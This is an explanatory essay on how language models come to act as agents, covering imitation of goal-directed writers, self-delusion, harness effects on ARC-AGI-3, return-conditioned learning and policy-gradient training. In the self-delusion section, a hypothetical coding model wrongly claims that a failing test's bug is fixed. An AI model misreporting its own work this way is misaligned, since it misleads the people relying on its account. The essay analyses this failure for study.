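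In the same interview, Sutton calls fluid use of language "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Sequoia's summary of the episode applies the figure to language models themselves, but the transcript shows him making an offhand estimate of how much of intelligence involves language, and he gives no method for it. He had just described language models as an amazing scientific breakthrough and was objecting to people who treat them as the whole of AI. He had given language less credit when speaking to Patel, calling it "a small veneer on the surface". He did not withdraw his earlier argument, since in 2026 he still named having a goal as a central part of the mind.

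### Imitating writers who had goals

When Patel suggested that language models must have a model of the world, Sutton answered that they only mimic people, who do have one. But people write to achieve things, so a system that predicts their writing well may have to capture what they were trying to achieve.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that a language model predicting text sometimes infers a rough and partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. Andreas also claims that these representations shape what the model generates, much as a writer's intentions shape a text.

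Andreas first tests the claims on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Although the encyclopedia contradicted itself, the network's own articles divided much as the authors did: 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. Given the network's internal state at the fifth token, a simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

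Andreas also reviews experiments on real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found one unit whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In another experiment, on descriptions of laboratory procedures, researchers edited a model's representation of a full beaker to represent an empty one. The model then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out.

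Andreas discusses goals using results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and included truthful answers to other questions, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

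The TruthfulQA result is the closest to Sutton's argument but also the weakest evidence. In the beaker and review experiments, researchers changed something inside the network and saw the output change, which is good evidence of cause and effect. In the TruthfulQA experiment, they changed only the prompt, which contained examples as well as a description of the professor's aims, so the model may have represented a goal or matched a style of answering.

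In the failing-test example, suppose that 20% of the programmers who wrote the base model's training text always read the log first and the other 80% always edited at once. A prompt that made the first group the only plausible source of the text would lead the model to read the log in nearly every run. This imitation would raise its success rate from 35.6% to about 58%, with no reward and no change to its parameters. The rate would not reach 90%, because the model would also copy the mistakes these programmers made after reading the log.

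A goal expressed in a model's text may not belong to the model itself. Andreas denies that the network trained on the encyclopedia is an agent as a whole, because its beliefs are not consistent from one article to the next. He also thought that the language models of 2022 lacked mechanisms that a robust agent needs, including ones for forming new long-term memories and solving planning problems. *Simulators* distinguishes the model, which it calls the simulator, from the characters the model produces, which it calls simulacra. It compares the model to a law of physics, which governs both people with plans and rocks without them. In a conventional reinforcement learning system, the trained policy and the agent are the same thing, whereas a language model can write both characters in a quarrel and stop producing them when the scene ends.

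The essay generalises this into a "prediction orthogonality thesis". A model whose only objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to the model's own.

A system that simulates a goal behaves differently from one that has the goal when failure is the likely outcome. *Simulators* gives the example of an ambitious villain. In stories, the villain's plan often collapses because of a mistake made out of pride, so a good predictor will write the mistake in. A system that had the plan's success as its goal would leave it out. Similarly, if a coding system's first two edits have failed, the transcript may look like the work of a struggling programmer, and the most likely third edit may be another bad one.

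*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) keeps this account for models that have had further training. It argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something roughly like a character in a story that the model generates.

If imitation can produce purposeful choices, then Sutton's conclusion is correct about the training objective but is not enough to predict how the trained model will behave. That depends on whom the context leads the model to imitate.

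### A model's own output as evidence

Prediction and action also differ in how tokens serve as evidence. A predictor uses each token as evidence about who wrote the text and what that person knew. This works for recorded text, but a token that the model produced itself is no evidence of what anybody knew. Ignoring this difference leads to an error that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call self-delusion and analyse in *Shaking the foundations*.

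In one example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records do not show that the expert already knew where the prize was.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. When the model watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

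P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

When the expert chooses a box, the model correctly predicts with certainty that the prize is in it. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of ½ and samples one, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1, although the true probability is ½. The same error would occur if it had sampled box 2.

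The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which causal inference writes as do(a). The notation means that something set the action without regard to where the prize was. The choice then carries no information about θ:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

If the box contains a frog, the model can treat that observation as ordinary evidence and infer that the prize is in the other box. Under this rule, a system learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

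Repeated choices make the error worse. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, where the best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert doesn't know which lever is best, so it starts by giving each a probability of 0.2.

Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Treating the pull as the expert's raises the probability that lever 3 is best from 0.2 to 0.6, before any result. The loss then lowers it to

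(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.33

After losing, the model is more confident in lever 3 than when it started. With the pull treated as an intervention, the probability goes directly from 0.2 to

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.08

Ortega and colleagues report three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same bad lever nineteen times and won only five rounds. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers early on, and in every run it chose the best lever in at least four of the last five rounds. Three runs are too few to measure how much the methods differ, but the arithmetic shows why the pattern occurs.

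The same thing could happen with the failing test. Suppose that the 80% of programmers who edited at once did so because a colleague had told them which file contained the bug, and that 90% of their edits worked. The base model also tends to edit at once, but it lacks the colleague's information, and its immediate edits pass 30% of the time. If the model treats its own edit as a programmer's, it would put the probability of passing at 0.9 and might then write that the bug is fixed.

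The size of this error depends on what the model can observe. If a tool loop returns the test result, the model has direct evidence about the bug and relies little on its own edit as evidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when observations reveal the hidden facts and potentially large when observations are ambiguous. They illustrate the error in language models with an invented conversation in which a fast-food system says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again.

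They also describe a way to train the error out. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples its own action, which is added to the history. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss is based on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. With enough training, the model learns to discount its own past choices as evidence. The method requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available throughout training. A collection of finished text doesn't show what its writers would have done after a different first step, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem. They warn that models that choose actions by conditioning on a desired outcome can make the same error. Standard reinforcement learning avoids it because its mathematics treats an action as set from outside, not as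 evidence about the environment.

### Text prediction after training on human feedback

If predicting and acting are different jobs, training a model for one might make it worse at the other. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The study compared two families of openly available base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that developers had tuned to be assistants. The test text came from nine collections, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news stories and conversations with chat assistants.

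Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty per token. An average penalty of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The tuned models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on assistant conversations. They remained worse after both kinds of model received more next-token training on each collection of text.

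Li and colleagues tested whether tuning had distorted only the models' probabilities and not their ranking of likely tokens. They counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one when predicting the last word of a story passage. The average rose from 7.62 in the base model to 9.99 in the tuned one for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Tuning lowered the accuracy of the first guess much less in the larger model, from 67.6% to 66.5%, than in the smaller one, from 68.4% to 56.7%.

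The tuned models were far more certain on their own output than the base models. They gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers. They call the longer repeated passages "anchor spans" and suggest that these work like an outline, keeping a long answer on course.

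These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 and 2024. Li and colleagues also lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds. The assistants had learned from example answers before or alongside the feedback, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off will persist in later models, because an agent planning a long answer has to make its own later choices predictable, while a predictor has to preserve uncertainty about what other people will write. The failing test shows this conflict in a single state. The base model reads the log with probability 0.2, succeeds in 35.6% of runs, and has an average penalty of 0.50 when it predicts the first move of the programmers in its training text. If training raised that probability to 0.95 and changed nothing else, the model would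 succeed in 56.6% of runs, but its average penalty on the same programmers would rise to 2.41.

The same set of probabilities can't be best both for predicting a stranger's work and for fixing the program. A model could in principle use a different set for each task if its context indicated which one it should do. Li and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because prompts rarely specify everything a writer would need to decide and a network has limited capacity. They suggest using two models, one that acts and a base model that it can use to simulate what might happen next.

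## Acting without reinforcement learning

Some systems act without reinforcement learning, which makes them counterexamples to the claim that an agent needs it. A base model in a tool loop runs commands using only its next-token training, and it is an agent by the usual engineers' definition. Another kind of model learns to predict recorded actions along with the returns that followed them, and it acts when given a high return as its target. Both work well only under certain conditions.

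### One cycle of a tool loop

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe an agentic system as a program that runs ordinary next-token generation again and again. For the failing test, one cycle has four steps:

1. The program assembles a prompt from the instruction to make the test pass, a description of the available commands and a record of what has happened so far.
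2. The model generates text, often a few sentences about what to do and then a command, such as one that opens the error log.
3. The program finds the command in the text and executes it. Until then, nothing has happened outside the model.
4. The program adds the result, in this case the contents of the log, to the record and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model's output contains no command, and the program returns that output as the final answer.

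The model only generates text, and the program controls when to interrupt it. An error log is a likely continuation of a command to open one, so a base model that isn't interrupted after the command could make up a log and continue from it.

The program also controls how much of the record goes into the next prompt. Suppose it drops the log before the next edit, and the model then edits as it would have without reading anything. The value of reading the log would be 0.30 instead of 0.58, and the success rate would fall from 35.6% to 30%, even though the model is the same.

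### Gains from prompting alone

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of how well such a loop could work with prompting. It used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and left the parameters unchanged. The prompt contained one to six worked examples, in which a person had written down their thoughts, their actions and the results.

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. A thought is an action from L. It has no effect on the environment, but it becomes part of the context and changes what the model is likely to generate next. In a household game, for example, the model can write that desk lamps are usually on desks or shelves, and then go to a desk.

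That game, ALFWorld, has tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a lamp, and some take an expert more than 50 steps. ReAct completed 71% of 134 unseen games with its best prompt and averaged 57% over six prompts. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%. BUTLER, a system trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, reached 37%.

On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement in 40.0% of cases. Without generating thoughts, it succeeded in 30.1%. A system trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 instructions succeeded in 28.7%, and expert human shoppers succeeded in 59.6%.

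The base model PaLM, given a short prompt, beat a system trained with reinforcement learning, at least in 2022. But the two systems used different underlying models, and PaLM had learned a great deal about shopping and households from text, so the comparison doesn't measure what reinforcement learning would have added to PaLM.

Tools helped less with questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, slightly below the 29.4% that PaLM got by reasoning in text without looking anything up. In the failures that Yao and colleagues sampled, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% without tools and none with ReAct. However, 47% of ReAct's sampled failures were reasoning errors, which commonly involved the model repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding caused the repetition. A predictor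 is also prone to this failure because text that has already repeated itself is likely to continue doing so.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct succeeds because it alternates thoughts and actions. It attributes the performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test problem. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. If this is right, the model was still acting without reinforcement learning, but mostly by adapting a solution that a person had already written for a very similar task.

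Longer tasks were harder. In April 2023, the projects AutoGPT and BabyAGI attracted a lot of attention by running GPT-4 in a loop. GPT-4 could usually write a sensible task list, but it struggled to stay focused, according to Understanding AI, and most people had abandoned both projects by the end of the year.

The article compares this with an experiment by Stephane Ross, who trained a network to imitate his driving in a video game. Ross usually stayed near the middle of the track, so his recordings contained little about how to recover from the edge. A small mistake took the network somewhere unfamiliar, where it made a larger one. Even if mistakes were independent, a system with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step would complete 100 steps without one only 37% of the time, and it would do worse if each mistake made another more likely.

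### One model under two harnesses

The model may not have been the only cause of those failures. A more recent result shows how much depends on the program around it, called a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published two scores on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

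The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). The two scores also come from different reasoning effort settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with reasoning effort set to "none" they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

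OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but it is plausible that without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move.

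Both harnesses ran the same trained model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the harness. It doesn't show what a model can do without reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists among the methods used to train the model. Some of the harness's effect may also depend on training, since OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation.

The model also matters a great deal. Under the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored under the new harness, crediting the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

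### Predicting actions from returns

In a tool loop, the goal is usually an instruction in the prompt. Another approach makes the desired return itself part of the model's input. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did this for video games and simulated robots, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The method has five steps:

1. Collect recorded runs, both good and bad, as series of states, actions and rewards.
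2. For each step, calculate the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. A run with rewards of 0, 2 and 1 has returns-to-go of 3, 3 and 1.
3. Write each run as a sequence, R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, and so on, where R is the return-to-go.
4. Train the network to predict each recorded action from the part of the sequence before it.
5. To act, enter a high return and the current state, and execute the action that the network predicts. Then subtract the reward received from the requested return, add the new state and repeat.

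The training differs from ordinary imitation only in that the network is also given a measure of how well each run turned out. This lets it learn from bad runs without copying them later. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a network of connected points, with a penalty for every step. When they prompted it with the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths, although no expert had demonstrated any.

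The main comparison was with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that learns action values from recorded runs and keeps its estimates cautious. Atari scores were scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100, and robot scores so that an expert policy gets 100. In Key-to-Door, a player has to pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. The training data for this task was 10,000 runs of random actions.

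| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation without returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert (Atari) | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong (Atari) | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Simulated robots, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, success rate | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

Decision Transformer had its clearest advantage when the reward came late. In one robot task, Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of each run. CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. CQL has to pass value backwards one step at a time through the Bellman equation, whereas Decision Transformer receives the final return as an input from the first step.

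Imitating only the best runs accounts for some of these gains. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to imitate only the 10% of data from the runs with the highest returns. It matched Decision Transformer on a set of robot tasks, with an average of 56.7 against 56.1. On Key-to-Door, a model that imitated only the successful runs also matched Decision Transformer, with 95.1%. On Atari, where there was less data, imitating the top 10% worked much worse, scoring 2.5 on Pong. Training on the bad runs as well seems to help most when good runs are scarce.

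Decision Transformer shows that a system can learn to act well through prediction alone, without trial and error or a separate value function. Training still requires rewards, because every training sequence includes a return, which ordinary text lacks.

### Conditioning the base model on success

Asking for success selects the actions that appear in successful runs, which are not always the actions most likely to succeed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the formula for what a model would learn from unlimited data. If π is the policy that produced the recorded runs and g is the requested return,

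π(a | s, G = g) = π(a | s) × P(G = g | s, a) / P(G = g | s)

This is Bayes' rule. In the failing-test example, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the two probabilities on the right are the action value and the state value:

π(a | s, success) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 of the base model's runs as passes or failures, trains the model to predict actions from these labels, and then asks for a pass. At the start, the probability of reading the log becomes 0.20 × 0.58 / 0.356 = 0.33. Once the model has read the log, the probability of editing the named line becomes 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.58 = 0.93. The overall success rate is then

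0.33 × (0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.10) + 0.67 × 0.30 ≈ 0.48

| | Base model | Conditioned on success | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reading the log | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Probability of editing the named line after reading | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Overall success rate | 0.356 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The model still edits immediately two times in three. Of the 356 successful runs, 240 began with an immediate edit because the base model tried that so often. Most immediate edits fail, but a lucky guess gets the same "pass" label as a good decision. A prompt stating that the session ends with every test passing would have the same problem, even if the model followed it perfectly.

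Conditioning on success works when outcomes don't depend on luck. Suppose that edits to the named line always pass and all other edits always fail. The base model would then succeed in only 12% of runs, but in every successful run it would have read the log and edited the named line. Conditioned on success, the model would always do both, and so would always pass.

### Luck and the requested return

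Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ε be the largest probability, at any step, that an action has something other than its usual result. Let α be the share of recorded runs that achieved the requested return, and H the number of steps. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the system subtracts it from the request as it goes, the average return falls short of the requested one by at most

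ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a fully predictable environment, ε is 0, and the model achieves the return it is asked for if some recorded runs achieved it. In the failing-test example, ε is 0.3 because an immediate edit usually fails but passes three times in ten. With α = 0.356 and H = 2, the limit on the shortfall is about 5.8. The return can't exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing.

Asking the model for a different return sometimes solves the problem. For example, it might have to choose between a certain reward of 0.9 and a gamble that gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. If asked for 1, it always gambles, because only the gamble has given 1, and it averages 0.1. If asked for 0.9, it takes the certain reward. A different request doesn't help in the test the model fails, because the only possible returns there are 0 and 1, and 1 is already the better one to ask for.

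Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, designed a version of the board game Connect Four to show the same difficulty. The opponent plays perfectly, except for a small chance that it fails to block the rightmost column. A player can guarantee a win by playing well to the end, or can gamble by stacking four pieces on the right and hoping the opponent doesn't block them. A model trained on recorded games and asked for a win will gamble in proportion to how often the gamble appears among the recorded wins.

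Requesting a higher return than any in the data is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer could sometimes exceed the best recorded return, for example on Seaquest. But *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the return a model achieves can rise with the requested return up to about the best in the data, then drop sharply.

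### Good runs that nobody recorded

Even when luck plays no part, a collection of runs may contain every step of a good run, but no single run that has them all. Combining parts of different runs is called trajectory stitching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls difficulty with stitching "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers and covers variants designed to overcome it.

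The failing test illustrates this if the records are changed. In one group of runs, half the programmers edit immediately and half read the log first, but those who read it then always edit the wrong place. In another group, the bug report already includes the log, and the programmers always edit the named line. A method that learns values can combine the groups to calculate that having the log can be worth 0.90, so opening the log is also worth 0.90.

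A return-conditioned model does the opposite. Among runs that started without the log, reading it led to success 10% of the time and editing immediately did so 30% of the time, so conditioning on success lowers the probability of reading from 0.5 to 0.25. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a similar example in which actions have deterministic results, and show that even unlimited data doesn't solve the problem.

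More data can help when good runs are rare rather than absent, but the amount needed may be impractical. In another of their examples, with a task of H steps, fewer than one run in 10^(H/2) has a return high enough for the model to learn the right first action from it. For a task of 20 steps, that is fewer than one run in ten billion. A value-based method needs examples of the individual steps, which are much easier to collect.

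Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In one simulation, a moving point received a reward at a goal and a penalty in a ring around it. The recorded runs were random walks, which usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. On most of the standard robot datasets they tried, two value-based methods did better than Decision Transformer and a simpler return-conditioned model. The gap was widest in mazes that required stitching.

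That seems to contradict the 2021 results, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues used newer value-based methods than CQL and included harder datasets. They also found a case that favours conditioning. With only 25 human demonstrations of a task with a pen, Decision Transformer performed best, and one of the value-based methods was highly unstable. With 5,000 expert runs of the same task, the value-based methods recovered.

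For the failing test, a developer could let the conditioned model produce new runs, then label those and train on them as well. If the second round used only the new runs, the model would read the log 58% of the time and succeed in 64% of runs, and further rounds would bring its success rate closer to 90%. But the model would then be trying actions and repeating the ones that worked, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning.

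## What reinforcement learning changes

A model that generates its own runs and trains again on the successful ones improves with each round. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, do this in small steps. Their update is nearly the same as in next-token training, except that it is multiplied by the return.

### The policy gradient

Let τ stand for a complete run, P(τ) for its probability under the current policy and G(τ) for its return. The expected return is

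J(θ) = Σ P(τ) × G(τ), summed over all possible runs.

Training needs the gradient of this quantity, ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises it fastest. The derivation has three steps:

1. The parameters affect how likely each run is, but not the return it earns. So ∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) × G(τ).
2. There are far too many possible runs to add up. But calculus gives ∇P = P × ∇log P, which turns the sum into an average that a program can estimate from a sample of runs: ∇J = E[G(τ) × ∇log P(τ)].
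3. P(τ) is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ.

The result is

∇J = E[G(τ) × (∇log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + …)]

The method works without a transition model because the environment's terms drop out. It needs only the runs, their returns and the probabilities the policy assigned to its actions.

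The failing test provides a check. Suppose that a single parameter, the log-odds of reading the log, controls the first choice. Raising it slightly increases the log-probability of reading at a rate of 0.8 and lowers that of editing at a rate of 0.2. Of the base model's 1,000 runs, 116 succeed after reading the log and 240 succeed after an immediate edit. The other 644 have a return of 0 and contribute nothing. The estimated gradient is

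(116 × 0.8 − 240 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.0448

This is positive, so the update makes reading more likely, even though twice as many successes began with an edit. A success after a rare action moves the parameter further than a success after a common one, which makes up for the rarity. In practice, training programs subtract a baseline, such as the average return or a critic's estimate, from the return, so that failures also lower the probability of the actions that led to them.

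Next-token training sums the same ∇log π terms, but it weights each by 1 and computes them on recorded text. Reinforcement learning therefore changes three things.

In reinforcement learning, the score measures the outcome of a run. The return of the whole run multiplies every term in the update, so a useless step in a successful run is reinforced as much as the step that fixed the bug. Only averaging over many runs distinguishes the two.

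In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts instead of other people's text. If it never opens the log during training, it can't learn that opening the log helps. If it starts to open the log more often, later batches contain more evidence about what to do after opening it.

The data also contain the model's own errors and what followed them. Understanding AI describes DAgger, a remedy that Stephane Ross and his adviser Drew Bagnell proposed for imitators such as Ross's racing-game network. While the network drove, Ross pressed the buttons he would have pressed, and the network then trained on his corrections. It could stay on the track after just a few laps.

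DAgger is still imitation, because an expert supplies the right action. Some of what people credit to reinforcement learning may therefore come from training on the model's own mistakes, with or without a reward. But nobody can correct every mistake a language model makes, so developers score the results automatically. The same article reports a 2025 comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. On unfamiliar problems, models got worse with more imitation training, while models trained with reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar ones. On familiar problems, imitation usually improved models faster than reinforcement learning did.

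### The KL penalty

With nothing to restrain it, the policy gradient would move all the probability to whichever action scores best. Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty helps to preserve what the model learned from text and limits the damage from a faulty reward. For a single choice, the objective is

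E[r] − β × Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. This requires r(a) − β log(π(a) / π₀(a)) to be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). Run backwards, the formula recovers differences in reward from changes in probability.

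For the first choice in the failing test, the rewards are 0.30 for editing immediately and 0.58 for reading the log, assuming behaviour after reading the log stays fixed. At β = 0.2, the weights are 0.8 × e^1.5 = 3.59 for editing and 0.2 × e^2.9 = 3.63 for reading, so the probability of reading rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

| β | Probability of reading the log | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.356 |
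| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

At β = 0.2, always reading the log would score lower on the objective than leaving the model unchanged. It would succeed in 58% of runs but incur a penalty of 0.32, for a total of 0.26, compared with 0.356 for the unchanged model. Conditioning on success multiplies the old probability by Q itself, which raised the probability of reading the log only to 0.33, whereas the strength of the exponential weighting can be adjusted.

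Training both choices together has a larger effect, because improving a later action raises the value of the earlier action that leads to it. At β = 0.2, the model would edit the named line 99% of the time after reading the log. With the penalty subtracted, having read the log is worth 0.80 instead of 0.58, so the probability of reading it rises to 0.75 and the success rate to 74%.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

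The Chinese company DeepSeek tested training on outcomes with almost nothing else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, or code that passed its tests, and gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question, so it needs no critic.

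Over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Although DeepSeek had not rewarded length or checking, the answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model more often checked earlier steps and tried a different method.

The KL coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy. In the failing-test example, a β that small would make the probability of reading the log almost 1. R1-Zero could also move far from the original base model, because the penalty applied only to its distance from a recent version of the policy.

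Training could also change behavior that the reward didn't measure. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that training on outcomes can transform a language model's behaviour without a learned value function. It is weaker evidence about agents, because in each run the model wrote one long answer without using tools or receiving outside results, and the reward could not depend on its effects on an environment.

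### Models that state one action and take another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler decision that does involve feedback. A model presses one of several buttons in each of 50 rounds and is shown the payoff. The buttons have different average payoffs, so to do well the model has to try buttons it has rarely pressed before settling on one. A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each button's average payoff so far, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed fewer times, and picks the button with the highest total.

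Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters, to write out UCB, calculate the totals and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the correct button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

The two smaller versions, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, had problems too. With ten buttons, the smallest tried only 40% of them on average. It also tended to repeat the most frequent action in its context, regardless of the reward. When one action had filled the recent history, it chose that action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this repetition comes from next-token training, since similar copying appears in other systems trained by imitation.

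They then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning and the payoffs that followed. This narrowed the gap between both models' results and the best possible play. The smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons, and when its history contained few repetitions, it copied the most frequent action in 35% of its choices, down from 70%. It still copied too often when the history contained long runs of repetition. Adding a bonus of 1 during training for trying each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

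In noughts and crosses, where each move changes the position, the smallest model's average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average, though it needed a list of legal moves in its prompt.

These results suggest that a model can describe a good decision without being disposed to make it, and that reinforcement learning can change that disposition. The evidence is indirect because the detailed measurement of this gap used the largest model, while the training used the smaller ones. Other methods also helped. The smallest model played about as well as UCB after learning to imitate 32,000 UCB runs, and the largest came close to UCB without training when a rule made it try every button once. Reinforcement learning matters more when there is no expert to imitate and no known rule to apply.

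### Longer games

In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on two games in which early moves affect what happens later. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid of ice to reach a goal, and stepping into a hole ends the game. In Snake, the reward is 1 for each apple and −3 for a collision, which ends the game. The training method credited every move with the game's total reward.

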